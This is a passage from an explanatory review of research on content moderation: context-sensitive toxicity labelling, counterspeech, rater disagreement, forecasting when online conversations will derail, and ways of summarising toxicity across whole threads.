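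xₘ′ = f(Σₙ αₘₙWxₙ)

Here xₙ is the vector of a neighbouring comment n, W is a set of numbers learned in training, and f is a simple fixed function. The weight αₘₙ determines how much comment n influences comment m and depends on the content of both. After one round of updates, a comment's vector includes information from its parent, and after three, it includes information from comments three steps away. The classifier combines the updated vector with the comment's original vector and predicts whether the comment is abusive.

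| Classifier | F1 | Correct when context was needed | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 0.745 | 70.7% | 81.7% |
| Context and comment joined as one text | 0.742 | 70.8% | 82.3% |
| Network of replies, three rounds | 0.762 | 74.1% | 84.2% |

Using the structure of the replies helped, but joining the texts did not. The comparison isn't perfect, because the classifier for joined texts used a different language model that could read longer passages. The network improved results by 3.4 percentage points for comments that raters had needed context to understand, but also by 2.5 points for comments they had understood without it. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning that abuse tends to appear near other abuse, which is useful for prediction but unfair to a polite person in an abusive thread.

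Classifiers needed at least three rounds to catch "No u". But F1 over the whole test was 0.761 with two rounds and 0.762 with three, so comments that far back seldom made a difference. The data came from 16 Reddit communities known for abuse, and the results might differ elsewhere.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) extended in-context rating to six languages: Arabic, Dutch, English, German, Spanish and Turkish. They divided Reddit discussions into chains of four to ten comments, each a reply to the one before. Three fluent speakers of each language read the chain and said whether a comment might be toxic, whether it argued against the previous comment, and what it implied about whom. People rated just under 3,000 comments, and GPT-4o labelled another 125,000 for training.

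Raters who had read the chain still often disagreed about toxicity, with an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.42, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. On the same question, GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.77 and a smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing in proportion to how common each answer was. Newer models would probably do better. Schouten and colleagues did not collect ratings without context, so their study shows how hard in-context judgement is but not how often context changed the answer.

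### Replies that oppose hate

Context matters most for counterspeech, replies that oppose hate. People who object to an insult often repeat it or answer with one of their own. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each a parent and its reply, in which at least one comment contained a word from a list of hateful terms. One group of raters saw the parent before the reply, and another saw only the reply. Both groups classified the reply as hate, counterspeech or neutral.

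Each row of the table covers the replies that were given one label when raters saw the parent comment, and shows how raters labelled them without it.

| Label with the parent | Hate without it | Counterspeech without it | Neutral without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counterspeech | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

Only about a quarter of counterspeech comments were recognisable as counterspeech without the parent comment. More than half looked neutral. One said that "the poor mail carrier" didn't deserve something, in reply to a threat to defecate in a woman's mailbox. Almost a fifth looked like hate. "You're a sick person" reads as an attack on its own, but raters accepted it as counterspeech when they saw that it replied to someone who had told another user to watch incest pornography.

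In Yu and colleagues' table, 55.1% of the replies that raters labelled counterspeech when they saw the parent comment were labelled neutral without it. The paper reverses this, as if 55.1% of apparent counterspeech had turned out to be neutral once raters saw the parent. It also says that judgements changed for most comments, but the table, combined with how common each label was in context, implies that about 38% changed. Seeing the parent raised the share of replies labelled counterspeech from about 12% to 23%, while the share labelled hate rose only from about 25% to 28%.

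These rates are much higher than the 5% in the earlier experiments because Yu and colleagues looked for conversations containing hateful words and used three labels instead of two. Some of the changes also come from differences between the two groups of raters. The figures are therefore a poor guide to an ordinary comment section, but a moderator dealing with a hateful thread should expect many of its replies to look different in context.

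Their classifiers did significantly better when given the parent comment, unlike the early Wikipedia classifiers. This fits the explanation that classifiers can learn to use context if the training data contains enough comments where context matters.

Counterspeech can be toxic. The sister who answers a sneer with "Go to hell, you pathetic little man" is defending her brother and insulting a stranger. Raters who must choose one label have to decide which of these is more important. Schouten and colleagues instead asked about toxicity and counterspeech separately. In one of their threads, about Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride march in Warsaw, one user defends the refugees' right to protest. Raters labelled most of that user's replies counterspeech, including one that compared keeping quiet to ignoring a rape. They judged the last reply, which calls the other user homophobic and not worth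 talking to, potentially toxic.

Models were poor at identifying replies that argued against the previous comment. GPT-4o's average F1 was 0.88, only slightly above the 0.85 expected from guessing in proportion to how common such replies were.

### Who is speaking and who is reading

Some of the relevant context isn't in the thread. A gay man who greets his friends with a slur that others use against them (a reclaimed slur) may be expressing affection, but the same greeting from a hostile stranger is abuse. A rater who sees the greeting and its parent comment may not know which of the two people wrote it.

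Judgements of toxicity also depend on who is reading. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,000 ratings of posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women, and Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. Half of each post's raters belonged to the group it was about, and all of them judged whether the post would be toxic to that group. The two halves disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders were generally more likely to call a post toxic. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw.

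This can be consistent with Kumar and colleagues' finding that LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call comments toxic. Their raters judged comments of every kind, whereas the raters here judged posts about a particular group and had to consider how that group would react. Someone can be more sensitive to abuse in general and still be better at recognising a harmless remark about their own group.

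Suvarna and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a preceding and a following comment for each post, in friendly and harmful versions. Raters more often changed their labels from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to harmless for posts about the other groups. Because a language model wrote the surrounding comments and the posts were also machine-generated, these results show that context can shift judgements in either direction, but not how often it does so in real conversations.

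The researchers then compared several tools with the judgements of raters from the group concerned. Perspective was right about 58.6% of the test posts, and 57.3% when context was added. About 60% of the whole collection was non-toxic, so labelling every post harmless would have done at least as well. A model the researchers trained on their own data was right 75.2% of the time, and 74.5% with context. The same model trained on outsiders' labels was right 72.3% of the time. With only 669 test posts, the 2.9-point difference between the two training sets could be due to chance.

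### Is toxicity a property of text?

These results raise the question of what a toxicity label describes. In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) argue that words become toxic only when somebody interprets them in a particular situation, so the same comment can be toxic to one reader and harmless to another without either being mistaken. They reject the view that a comment has a toxicity of its own, which context helps people and programs estimate more accurately.

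They propose that a comment is toxic to a reader if the reader thinks it breaks a relevant social norm and experiences stress as a result. Let ν be how strongly the reader perceives a violation and σ how much stress the comment causes, both between 0 and 1. Toxicity for that reader is then some function of the two that is zero if either is zero, such as

τ = ν × σ

The suggested score for a whole audience is a weighted average of τ. Suppose the sister reads "They really will hire anybody these days" with ν = 0.9 and σ = 0.8, so the comment's toxicity for her is τ = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For a passer-by who sees nothing worse than a grumpy remark, the values might be 0.4 and 0.1, which gives 0.04. If the sister and 99 such passers-by read the thread and everybody counts equally, the average is about 0.05. If her reaction counts for half because the comment is about her family, the average is 0.38.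 The formula doesn't determine which weighting is right, but using it requires the designer of the measure to state whose reactions count and by how much.

Berezin and colleagues argue that giving a classifier the parent comment doesn't solve the problem if it still has to predict a single correct label. They would keep existing classifiers as estimates of ν, provided the designer states the assumed norms and situation. They would also test whether a tool's output changes when the same words appear in a different relationship, and whether it reports uncertainty when information about the speaker or audience is missing.

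Their definition has some awkward consequences. By their own account, a hostile message in Chinese is not toxic to a recipient who can't read it, yet a moderator would have good reason to act against the sender. A politician caught lying might sincerely find a reporter's questions disrespectful and stressful, which would make them toxic to him. Berezin and colleagues respond to such concerns by separating measurement from enforcement, so a high score need not lead to removal. They also acknowledge that the reader's stress, the relationship between the people and the relevant norms are often impossible to observe.

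The two views differ on what disagreement among well-informed raters means. If a comment has one true level of toxicity, showing raters more of the conversation should usually make them agree more. In Madhyastha and colleagues' comparison of men and women, however, agreement fell from 0.36 to 0.20 on Fleiss's kappa when raters saw the title and image. This favours Berezin and colleagues' view, but only weakly, because the raters also had more material to judge.

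Schouten and colleagues examined raters' disagreements about what 47 English comments implied. On some questions, the raters all gave the same answer for only about a third of the comments. After the researchers corrected mistakes and allowed for different but equally true answers, the raters all agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question analysed. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but reasonable readings. Some real disagreement about meaning therefore remains even with context, but much of the apparent disagreement comes from errors or from how the questions divide up the answers.

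A practical objection to showing raters the preceding comments is that it costs more and seldom changes the label. Madhyastha and colleagues paid six cents for a rating with context and three cents for one without, partly because the in-context task had more questions. At those rates, three ratings for each of 10,000 comments would cost $1,800 instead of $900. If 5% of labels changed, each change would cost the forum $1.80. That is poor value if the labels only help moderators decide which comments to read first, but it may be good value for a moderator about to ban someone, or for a researcher estimating prevalence, since context more than doubled the toxic share of the large Wikipedia collection.

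Showing people the parent comment only when it is likely to matter takes less work. The news study trained a version of BERT to predict, from the comment alone, how much its score would change in context. Of 250 comments the model chose from the rest of the Civil Comments collection, 99 proved context-sensitive, compared with 43 of 250 chosen at random. Giving the model the parent as well didn't improve its predictions, perhaps because a reply such as "NO!!" plainly depends on what came before it. However, the study's test of how well the model identified context-sensitive comments counted only those that became less toxic in context, so the model may be better at finding false alarms than at finding insults that look harmless.

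## Detecting a conversation that is turning hostile

Reading the parent comment helps people judge a comment after it is posted, but a moderator would often rather know that an argument is about to turn hostile, while there is still time to calm it down. Researchers call it derailment when participants in a civil conversation begin to attack each other personally. The comments before the attack are usually polite enough to get low toxicity scores, so a tool that scores comments one at a time may flag nothing until someone posts the attack.

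### Two civil openings

Two conversations between Wikipedia editors about the Dyatlov Pass incident, the unexplained deaths of a group of hikers in the Urals, show how hard it is to detect a conversation that is turning hostile. In one, an editor asks why the article doesn't mention a supposed clash with foreign agents, and another asks in reply whether they should include a bad source just because it exists. In the other conversation, an editor asks whether a newspaper is a reliable source, says that the article "seems" to rely on it heavily, and offers to look for others. Another editor replies that the newspaper is presumably as reliable as any other.

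Both openings are civil, but one of the conversations ended with one editor asking another, "What the hell is wrong with you?" Most people would probably guess the first. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a study by researchers from Cornell University, Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, tested whether people and software can make such guesses reliably.

The researchers started with about 50 million conversations from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Attacks are rare there, so they used Perspective to find likely examples. A conversation became a candidate for derailment if a comment after the first exchange scored at least 0.6 for toxicity and every comment before it scored below 0.4. The high-scoring comment also had to come from one of the two people in the first exchange, which excluded passing vandals. Conversations in which every comment scored below 0.4 became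 candidates for the calm group.

Three raters then read each possibly derailed conversation from the beginning and judged whether the last comment was a personal attack on someone else in the conversation. They also named the target, to show that they had read the whole conversation. All three saw an attack in only 14% of these conversations. Other raters checked that the earlier comments were civil.

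Finally, the researchers paired each derailed conversation with the calm one closest in time from the same discussion page. Without this step, a program could do well just by learning that editors quarrel more about some topics, such as politics, than others. The pairing produced 1,270 conversations, or 635 pairs, with an average of 4.6 comments per conversation.

The 14% figure shows the risk of counting derailments from scores alone. By the researchers' strict standard, which required all three raters to agree, treating every jump from below 0.4 to 0.6 or more as a derailment would have exaggerated the number about sevenfold. The figure isn't Perspective's precision, though, because of that unanimity rule and because a comment can be toxic without attacking anyone in the conversation. Looking for these jumps also misses attacks that Perspective scores low, such as the sneer about the woman's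 brother.

### What the first exchange reveals

Conversations that later derailed were more likely to open with a direct question or a sentence beginning with "you", while those that stayed calm more often opened with a greeting, a request for help or a hedge such as "I don't think". First replies contained more second-person pronouns in the derailed conversations and more sentences beginning with "I" or "we" in the calm ones.

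The other person sometimes showed these signs too. When the future attacker wrote the first comment, the other person's reply also tended to be blunt, but when the future attacker replied, the first commenter sounded much like someone starting a calm conversation.

Zhang and colleagues then gave people and classifiers the first comment and first reply from both conversations in a pair, and asked which conversation would end in an attack. Guessing would be right half the time.

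| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Editors' experience and whether they were anonymous | 51.2% |
| Individual words | 56.7% |
| Type of opening, such as a factual dispute or an offer to cooperate | 59.2% |
| Politeness cues | 60.5% |
| Perspective's toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| Politeness cues and type of opening | 61.6% |
| The same, plus toxicity scores | 64.9% |
| People | 72% |

Toxicity scores did as well as politeness cues at predicting which conversations would turn hostile, even though every comment in the first exchange scored below 0.4. Differences between low scores can therefore be informative, and a moderator who ignores every score under a threshold loses that information. However, the comparison favours Perspective, the source of the toxicity scores, because it was trained on Wikipedia comments and was used to help select these conversations.

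The accuracy figure for people comes from the majority vote of three volunteers on 100 pairs. With so few pairs, people's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 81%, but they probably did notice something the cues did not capture. When the attack came later, after the fourth comment, politeness cues and type of opening together were still right 67.4% of the time.

None of this proves that bluntness causes attacks. Two editors who already dislike each other may skip the greeting, and making them say hello wouldn't necessarily prevent the quarrel.

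### Updating the forecast after every comment

A forecast based on the first exchange can't take account of an insult in the fifth comment or an apology in the sixth. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, built a model called CRAFT that revises its forecast whenever somebody posts. It first converts the new comment into a vector. It then combines that vector with a running summary of the conversation:

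hₙ = f(hₙ₋₁, cₙ)

Here cₙ is the vector for the nth comment, hₙ is the summary after that comment, and f is a learned function. A final step converts hₙ into the probability that an attack is coming.

Only a few thousand conversations had labels, too few to train a model like CRAFT. It therefore first learned to write the next reply in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations. Without that stage, CRAFT did no better than guessing.

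The following conversation about Belgian politics, from their paper, ended in a personal attack. The numbers are invented to show how a comment-level score and a forecast can differ.

| Comment | Toxicity score | Forecast of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann asks what a phrase in the article refers to and suggests adding dates in 2010 and 2011. | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 2. Ben says no, it refers to a crisis that began in 2007. | 0.03 | 0.31 |
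| 3. Ann replies that this merges two crises, and asks for reliable sources that date it from 2007. | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 4. Ben says sarcastically that she objects because it doesn't fit her argument. | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 5. Ann asks again where the source is. | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| 6. Ben says she can't "sanely" claim that there were two crises. | 0.29 | 0.74 |

A moderator who reviews comments that score 0.7 or more would see none of these. With a forecast threshold of 0.55, the alarm comes after the fourth comment. The fifth comment only asks for a source and gets a low toxicity score, but the forecast rises because Ann is asking for the second time and Ben has not answered.

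CRAFT's predictions depend partly on the order of the comments. When the researchers shuffled the earlier comments in Wikipedia conversations that CRAFT had flagged, it no longer flagged about a fifth of them at the same point.

They used 4,188 Wikipedia conversations, an enlarged version of the earlier collection, and 6,842 from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They trained CRAFT on most of each collection and tested it on the rest. Half of the conversations in each collection derailed. On ChangeMyView, a conversation counted as derailed if a moderator had removed a comment for rudeness or hostility. CRAFT counted as having predicted an attack if any forecast crossed the threshold beforehand.

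On Wikipedia, CRAFT correctly classified 66.5% of the conversations. It flagged 77% of those that led to an attack, but also 44% of those that stayed calm. When it correctly predicted an attack, its first warning came an average of three comments earlier. Over half of these warnings came at least three hours before the attack, and 39% came at least 12 hours before, which is enough time for a volunteer who checks twice a day.

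Predicting an attack is much less accurate than detecting one that is already visible. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) gave a small language model the Wikipedia conversations with and without their last comment. The model classified 95.5% of them correctly when it could read the attack, but only 65.4% when it had to predict one. The researchers then had a model write five possible continuations of each conversation and took a majority vote on whether they contained an attack, which improved the forecasts by 4 to 7 points over earlier methods. When they asked GPT-4o directly, with a few examples, it predicted an attack in 73.6% of the conversations, although only half contained one.

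### How good the forecasts are

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on an expanded ChangeMyView collection of 19,578 conversations, again half of them derailed. The table shows CRAFT, an early BERT model and two of the best language models. In the table, "warning" means the average number of comments between the first alarm and the attack.

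| Model | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False alarms in calm conversations | Warning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

Six years of progress in language models raised accuracy by about eight points. All 13 models are small by current standards, and larger ones might do better.

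The last column measures whether a model changes its mind when tension eases. A recovery occurs when the forecast crosses the threshold but has fallen back below it by the time only the final comment remains. This is correct if the conversation stays calm and incorrect if it derails after all. The score is the difference between the two, as a percentage of all conversations:

recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / all conversations

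Gemma2 made correct recoveries in 8.4% of conversations and incorrect ones in 6.6%, a difference of +1.8 percentage points. Half of the conversations were calm, so its false alarms affected about 17% of the total. It therefore withdrew roughly half of its false alarms and about one in six of its correct alarms.

CRAFT's higher recovery score is misleading because CRAFT had many more false alarms to withdraw. It withdrew 43% of its false alarms, while Gemma2 withdrew 49%. A comparison of the models should include these percentages as well as the recovery score.

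Tran and colleagues also ran Gemma2 on only the latest comment. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%, so much of what these models do is recognise individual tense comments. The earlier conversation mattered more for detecting when the tension had passed. Without it, Gemma2's recovery score fell from +1.8 to −4.7, meaning it withdrew more correct alarms than false ones.

This is probably because the models are trained only to predict whether a conversation's final comment is an attack, given all the comments before it. The training data therefore includes few conversations that have just reached their worst moment and are about to improve, so the models tend to overestimate the danger then. Setting the threshold above 0.5 partly corrects for this. *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, by Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), reports training on unfinished conversations as well.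 With carefully labelled data, the warnings came earlier and overall performance fell slightly, but with noisier labels performance fell badly.

As with toxicity scores, precision would be much lower on a real forum than on balanced test data, because most real conversations don't derail. If 5% did, only about one in ten of Gemma2's alarms would be correct. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge this limit and suggest a stricter threshold for practical use.

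### Knowing when to wait

People raise fewer false alarms than these models do. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time, choosing after each whether to raise an alarm or reveal the next comment. Volunteers scored if they raised the alarm before an attack appeared, or if they reached the end of a calm conversation without raising it.

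In the second round, after some practice, the volunteers raised false alarms in about 16% of the calm conversations, compared with 36% for Gemma2 on the same collection. But they caught only 56% of the attacks, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the model's. Each round included only 45 calm conversations per group, so the 16% is seven false alarms.

The volunteers timed their alarms better than the model did. The model's estimate of the risk fell immediately after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. On average, they raised the alarm at a lower estimated risk than the model did (0.61 versus 0.72), so they weren't simply waiting for stronger evidence.

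Kim and colleagues tried to make the model similarly slow to raise the alarm. When the risk crosses the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and Gemma2 estimates the risk again after each. If more than seven of the replies bring the risk back below the threshold, the system waits for the real reply instead of raising the alarm. In the Belgian conversation, it would have estimated whether Ann was likely to answer Ben's sarcasm calmly.

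| Method | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False alarms in calm conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Gemma2, waiting when recovery seems likely | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemma2 with a higher threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

Waiting prevented about eight false alarms per 100 calm conversations but missed about eight more attacks per 100 derailed ones. That tradeoff is good for a forum where calm conversations are far more common. But a higher threshold prevented as many false alarms and missed only slightly more attacks than waiting did. The researchers chose that threshold using the test results, which gave it an advantage, but most of the improvement still seems to come from acting less often. Simulating the replies adds a little accuracy and requires considerable computing.

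### Warning people while they write

A forecast can go to the people in the conversation instead of a moderator. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, built a browser extension called ConvoWizard for users of ChangeMyView. When someone clicked "reply", it showed whether CRAFT rated the conversation as tense. As they typed, it checked the draft every five seconds and showed whether posting it would raise or lower the estimated risk. It used shades of red and green, and its messages used the word "tension" to avoid blaming anyone.

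ConvoWizard could warn someone before they started writing a reply, whereas the warnings that Twitter and OpenWeb tested depended on how offensive the reply was.

All participants had the full tool for the first month, and 47 completed a survey afterwards. Just over half said the tool had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. About 68% thought its assessments were at least as good as their own. The participants had volunteered for a study of civility on a forum that already values it, so other people might be less receptive.

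For the next two months, the extension showed or hid its warnings at random for each post. Only 14 people completed this stage. The researchers compared 334 pairs of replies. Each pair contained one reply written with the tool and one that the same person wrote without it at a similar level of risk.

In tense conversations, people who saw a warning spent an average of 190 seconds on a reply, 9% longer than the 174 seconds they spent without one. Chang and colleagues suggest that the warnings made people reflect. But the tool also lengthened drafting by 7% in calm conversations, though that 7% increase was not statistically significant. Some of the extra time may therefore come from having a coloured box on the screen.

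The estimated risk also tended to fall as people revised a reply under a warning and to rise when they revised without one, but both correlations were tiny (−0.06 and 0.05). The measure has the same weakness as in the Twitter experiment, because the tool that gave the warning also scored the revisions. One participant said, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." That person may have become more considerate, or may just have learned which words trigger the orange warning.

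The replies changed a little. With a warning, 20% of sentences were questions, compared with 15% without, and more of the replies were formal. The researchers treat questions as a sign of interest in the other person's view, but direct questions were a warning sign in the Wikipedia study. They counted question marks, so "What do you mean?" and "What is wrong with you?" would both have counted as improvements. The researchers did not measure whether the conversations turned out better.

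False alarms were the main complaint. About 62% of those surveyed called them a common problem, compared with 34% for missed tension. One respondent said the tool seemed to flag tension everywhere. Another stopped paying attention to its assessments of drafts because they changed so often, which made even correct warnings useless to that person.

### Moderators who step in early

Wikipedia's moderators were already trying to prevent quarrels without such a tool. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, interviewed nine administrators, volunteers who can block other editors. Wikipedia's rules don't let them punish anyone before an offence, so they rely on informal methods. Some join the discussion and steer it back to the article, some leave a single neutral comment that addresses each side's concerns, and some remind everyone of the rules.

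A friendly reminder can backfire when it comes from an administrator, who has the power to block editors. One administrator had largely given up on reminders because editors assumed they were about to be punished.

The administrators' greatest difficulty was finding the right discussions in time. Four believed that they could confidently foresee trouble anywhere on Wikipedia, but the others could do so only on certain topics or among people they knew. Even when they spotted a risk, Wikipedia had no easy way to follow a single discussion. One administrator described leaving an argument and not being there when it escalated.

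Schluger and colleagues showed moderators a prototype that ranked live discussions by CRAFT's forecast and used arrows to mark those becoming tenser or calmer. A discussion about how to spell Korean names in the Latin alphabet topped one list, with a forecast of 0.776. Another, titled "donald trump is big gay", ranked well below it at 0.619. A moderator judging by titles would probably have opened them in the opposite order.

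The administrators mostly agreed with the forecasts, and several said they would use the ranking to decide what to read. One disagreed with a high forecast because the angry editor would probably just leave. No attack would follow, so a tool that predicts only attacks would record a good outcome and a false alarm, even though Wikipedia might have lost an editor.

Three of the administrators also wanted a summary of how each discussion had ended, because quarrels often drift far from the original topic. *How Did We Get Here?* (2024) addresses the related task of summarising a conversation's dynamics, meaning how the participants treat each other as it unfolds. An ordinary summary of the Belgian conversation would be that two editors disagreed about when a crisis began, whereas a summary of its dynamics might be that Ann asked twice for a source, and Ben grew sarcastic and did not provide one.

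A moderator can check such a summary against the thread, which isn't possible with a forecast of 0.74. But a busy moderator may read only the summary, so its wording can determine whom they blame. For example, "Ann asked twice for a source" and "Ann kept demanding sources" can describe the same two comments.

### Judging people for what they haven't said

A false alarm does little harm if a moderator just reads the discussion and moves on. But if a site locks every discussion that the forecast flags, it will end many that would have stayed civil, and no one will find out that those forecasts were wrong. At Gemma2's error rate, the site would lock about a third of the calm conversations.

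People may also start avoiding arguments, or avoiding the words that trigger a warning. One ConvoWizard user learned to leave out "you" and anything negative, whether or not the message was confrontational. This matters little in a debate about bus fares, but more when someone has good reason to be direct. Suppose the woman whose brother has just started at the library begins her answer to the stranger with "You're talking about my brother." Her sentence is civil, but it might draw a warning because it opens with "you", one of the signs that preceded attacks in Wikipedia discussions. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such tools could discourage disagreement and police the tone of people who already struggle to be heard.

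Several administrators wanted help working out who had provoked whom. Wikipedia editors use the term "civil POV (point of view) pushing" for wearing others down with relentless but polite argument until someone loses their temper. The administrators would treat the person who snapped more leniently if they knew the history, and some hoped a tool could identify the comment that set off the quarrel. Schluger and colleagues advise against using current forecasting models for this, because the models learn which comments tend to come before attacks and cannot distinguish a comment that provoked an attack from one that merely preceded it.

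Five of the nine also wanted information about the people in a discussion, such as their usernames, time on the site or past behavior. One suggested showing how a person's comments usually score, while admitting that this was "Big Brother territory". If a model misreads someone's dialect or manner, their past scores would carry that mistake into every new discussion they joined. Some of this information may not help. In the original Wikipedia study, editors' experience and whether they were anonymous predicted attacks no better than chance.

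## Building measures of whole conversations from comment scores

To compare thousands of finished conversations, researchers need a number for each one, which they usually get by combining the scores of its comments. Different ways of combining the scores can rank the same conversations differently, and each loses some information.

### Three threads with the same mean

Suppose three threads have six comments each, with these toxicity scores:

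| | Thread A | Thread B | Thread C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in order | 0.3 six times | 0.05 four times, then 0.8 twice | 0.8 twice, then 0.05 four times |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share scoring 0.6 or more | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Slope per comment | 0 | +0.17 | −0.17 |

A moderator would treat threads A, B and C quite differently, even though their mean toxicity scores are identical. Thread A might be a slightly testy discussion in which nobody insults anyone. Thread B is calm until its last two comments, while thread C opens with two insults and then settles down.

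The slope comes from fitting a straight line through the scores in the order people posted the comments:

slope = Σ(i − 3.5)(sᵢ − 0.3) / Σ(i − 3.5)²

Here sᵢ is the score of the ith comment, 3.5 is the average position and 0.3 is the mean score. For thread B this gives 3.0 / 17.5, so the scores rise by about 0.17 per comment.

Mean scores also tend to be close together, because most comments score low. Wang, Liu and Yoshida (2025), in *Understanding Toxic Interaction Across User and Video Clusters in Social Video Platforms*, scored 204,756 messages about a controversial reality show on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, and grouped the videos by who had commented on them. The groups' mean toxicity ranged only from 0.12 to 0.16, and the differences were not statistically significant. A gap of 0.04 could mean that every message was very slightly harsher, which hardly matters, or that about 6%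 of the messages were insults scoring 0.8 instead of ordinary remarks scoring 0.12, which readers would notice.

The maximum score picks out threads with at least one bad comment, but it tends to rise with thread length. If 5% of comments are toxic and they fall at random, a thread of five comments has a 23% chance of containing one, and a thread of 50 has a 92% chance. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* reports that more than 20% of abuse victims' questions on Reddit drew at least one toxic comment. The posts in its collection averaged six or seven comments, so a toxic share of about 3.5%, evenly spread, would produce that figure. Counting such threads is useful for finding out how many victims met with hostility, but it would be a poor way to compare that forum with a busier one.

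Most large studies measure a conversation's toxicity by the share of its comments that score above a threshold, which is easy to interpret and doesn't automatically rise with length. But with a threshold of 0.6, a comment scoring 0.61 counts as much as one scoring 0.99, and a thread where every comment scores 0.59 has a share of zero.

A slope can miss a quarrel. A thread that scores 0.05, 0.05, 0.8, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 has a slope of zero, just like thread A.

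### Who replied to whom

None of these summaries reflects which comment replied to which. To include that, researchers pair each reply with its parent comment and calculate how often the reply is toxic when the parent is toxic and when it isn't. The result depends on the shape of the thread. In the table, "chain" means each comment after the first replies to the one before it, and "star" means all five later comments reply to the first.

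| | Toxic replies to toxic parents | Toxic replies to non-toxic parents |
|---|---|---|
| Thread B, chain | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Thread B, star | No such parents | 2 of 5 |
| Thread C, chain | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Thread C, star | 1 of 5 | No such parents |

If Thread C is a chain, with each comment replying to the one before, it could be two people trading insults until others change the subject. If it is a star, with every comment replying to the first, it could be one insulting remark that draws one insult and four patient answers. The scores and their order are the same in both, but the slope of the scores against reply depth is −0.17 for the chain and −0.6 for the star.

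A single thread has too few parent-reply pairs to estimate these rates reliably, so researchers pool pairs from thousands of threads. Even in pooled data, if a veiled insult scores low, an angry reply to it will count as a toxic reply to a non-toxic parent.

Another approach links people instead of comments. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) connects each abusive account to the accounts that received its toxic replies, and gives repeated exchanges more weight. This can reveal one person pursuing another through many threads, which a summary of any single thread would miss. *Adverse Online Social Interactions* (2026) compares the toxicity of exchanges between friends and between foes, inside and outside their communities. It sorts people into communities before it measures toxicity, so a difference between communities is not simply a result of how it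 defined them.

### Longer threads, but not worsening ones

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of thread toxicity. It covers about 500 million comments from Facebook, Gab, Reddit, Telegram, Twitter, Usenet, Voat and YouTube, the oldest from 1989. The researchers divided the comments into 25 datasets by platform and topic. About three quarters of the comments came from Facebook news pages, but they analysed each dataset separately, so Facebook could not outweigh the other platforms.

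They counted a comment as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6, and defined a thread's toxicity as its share of toxic comments. Toxic comments were a small minority everywhere, making up 1% of comments in Reddit's science forum, 6% to 9% in most news discussions on the big platforms, and 19% on Voat, a lightly moderated imitation of Reddit that has since closed.

Avalle and colleagues then sorted the threads in each dataset by number of comments and compared the average toxicity of short and long ones. Longer threads were more toxic in almost every dataset, with political discussions on Usenet as the only clear exception. When the researchers randomly shuffled the toxicity labels among comments, the pattern almost always disappeared. How much time passed between a thread's first and last comments made little difference.

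The same data mostly contradict the idea that conversations get nastier as they go on. The researchers cut each of the longer threads into equal stretches from beginning to end and calculated the toxic share of each stretch. On average, that share stayed roughly level. In threads of six to 20 comments, the last three comments were no more toxic than the first three.

Both findings can be true if some threads are more toxic from the start and also grow longer. Suppose discussions of gardening attract ten comments each, one of them toxic, and discussions of abortion attract 100 each, with 20 toxic comments spread evenly through the thread. The longer threads then have twice the share of toxic comments, although neither kind becomes more toxic as it goes on.

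Toxicity can be level on average even when it rises or falls in individual threads. Threads B and C have an average slope of zero, although one deteriorates and the other recovers. The result is therefore compatible with the derailments in the previous section, but it does count against the idea that online arguments generally decay into abuse if they go on long enough.

Avalle and colleagues looked for what long, toxic threads have in common. In four datasets, they could estimate the politics of some commenters, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), from the news outlets those people liked, shared or commented on. They measured controversy as the standard deviation of these values, which is 0 if everyone sits at the same point and 1 if half the comments come from people at −1 and half from people at +1. Longer threads had more political disagreement, and toxicity rose with that disagreement.

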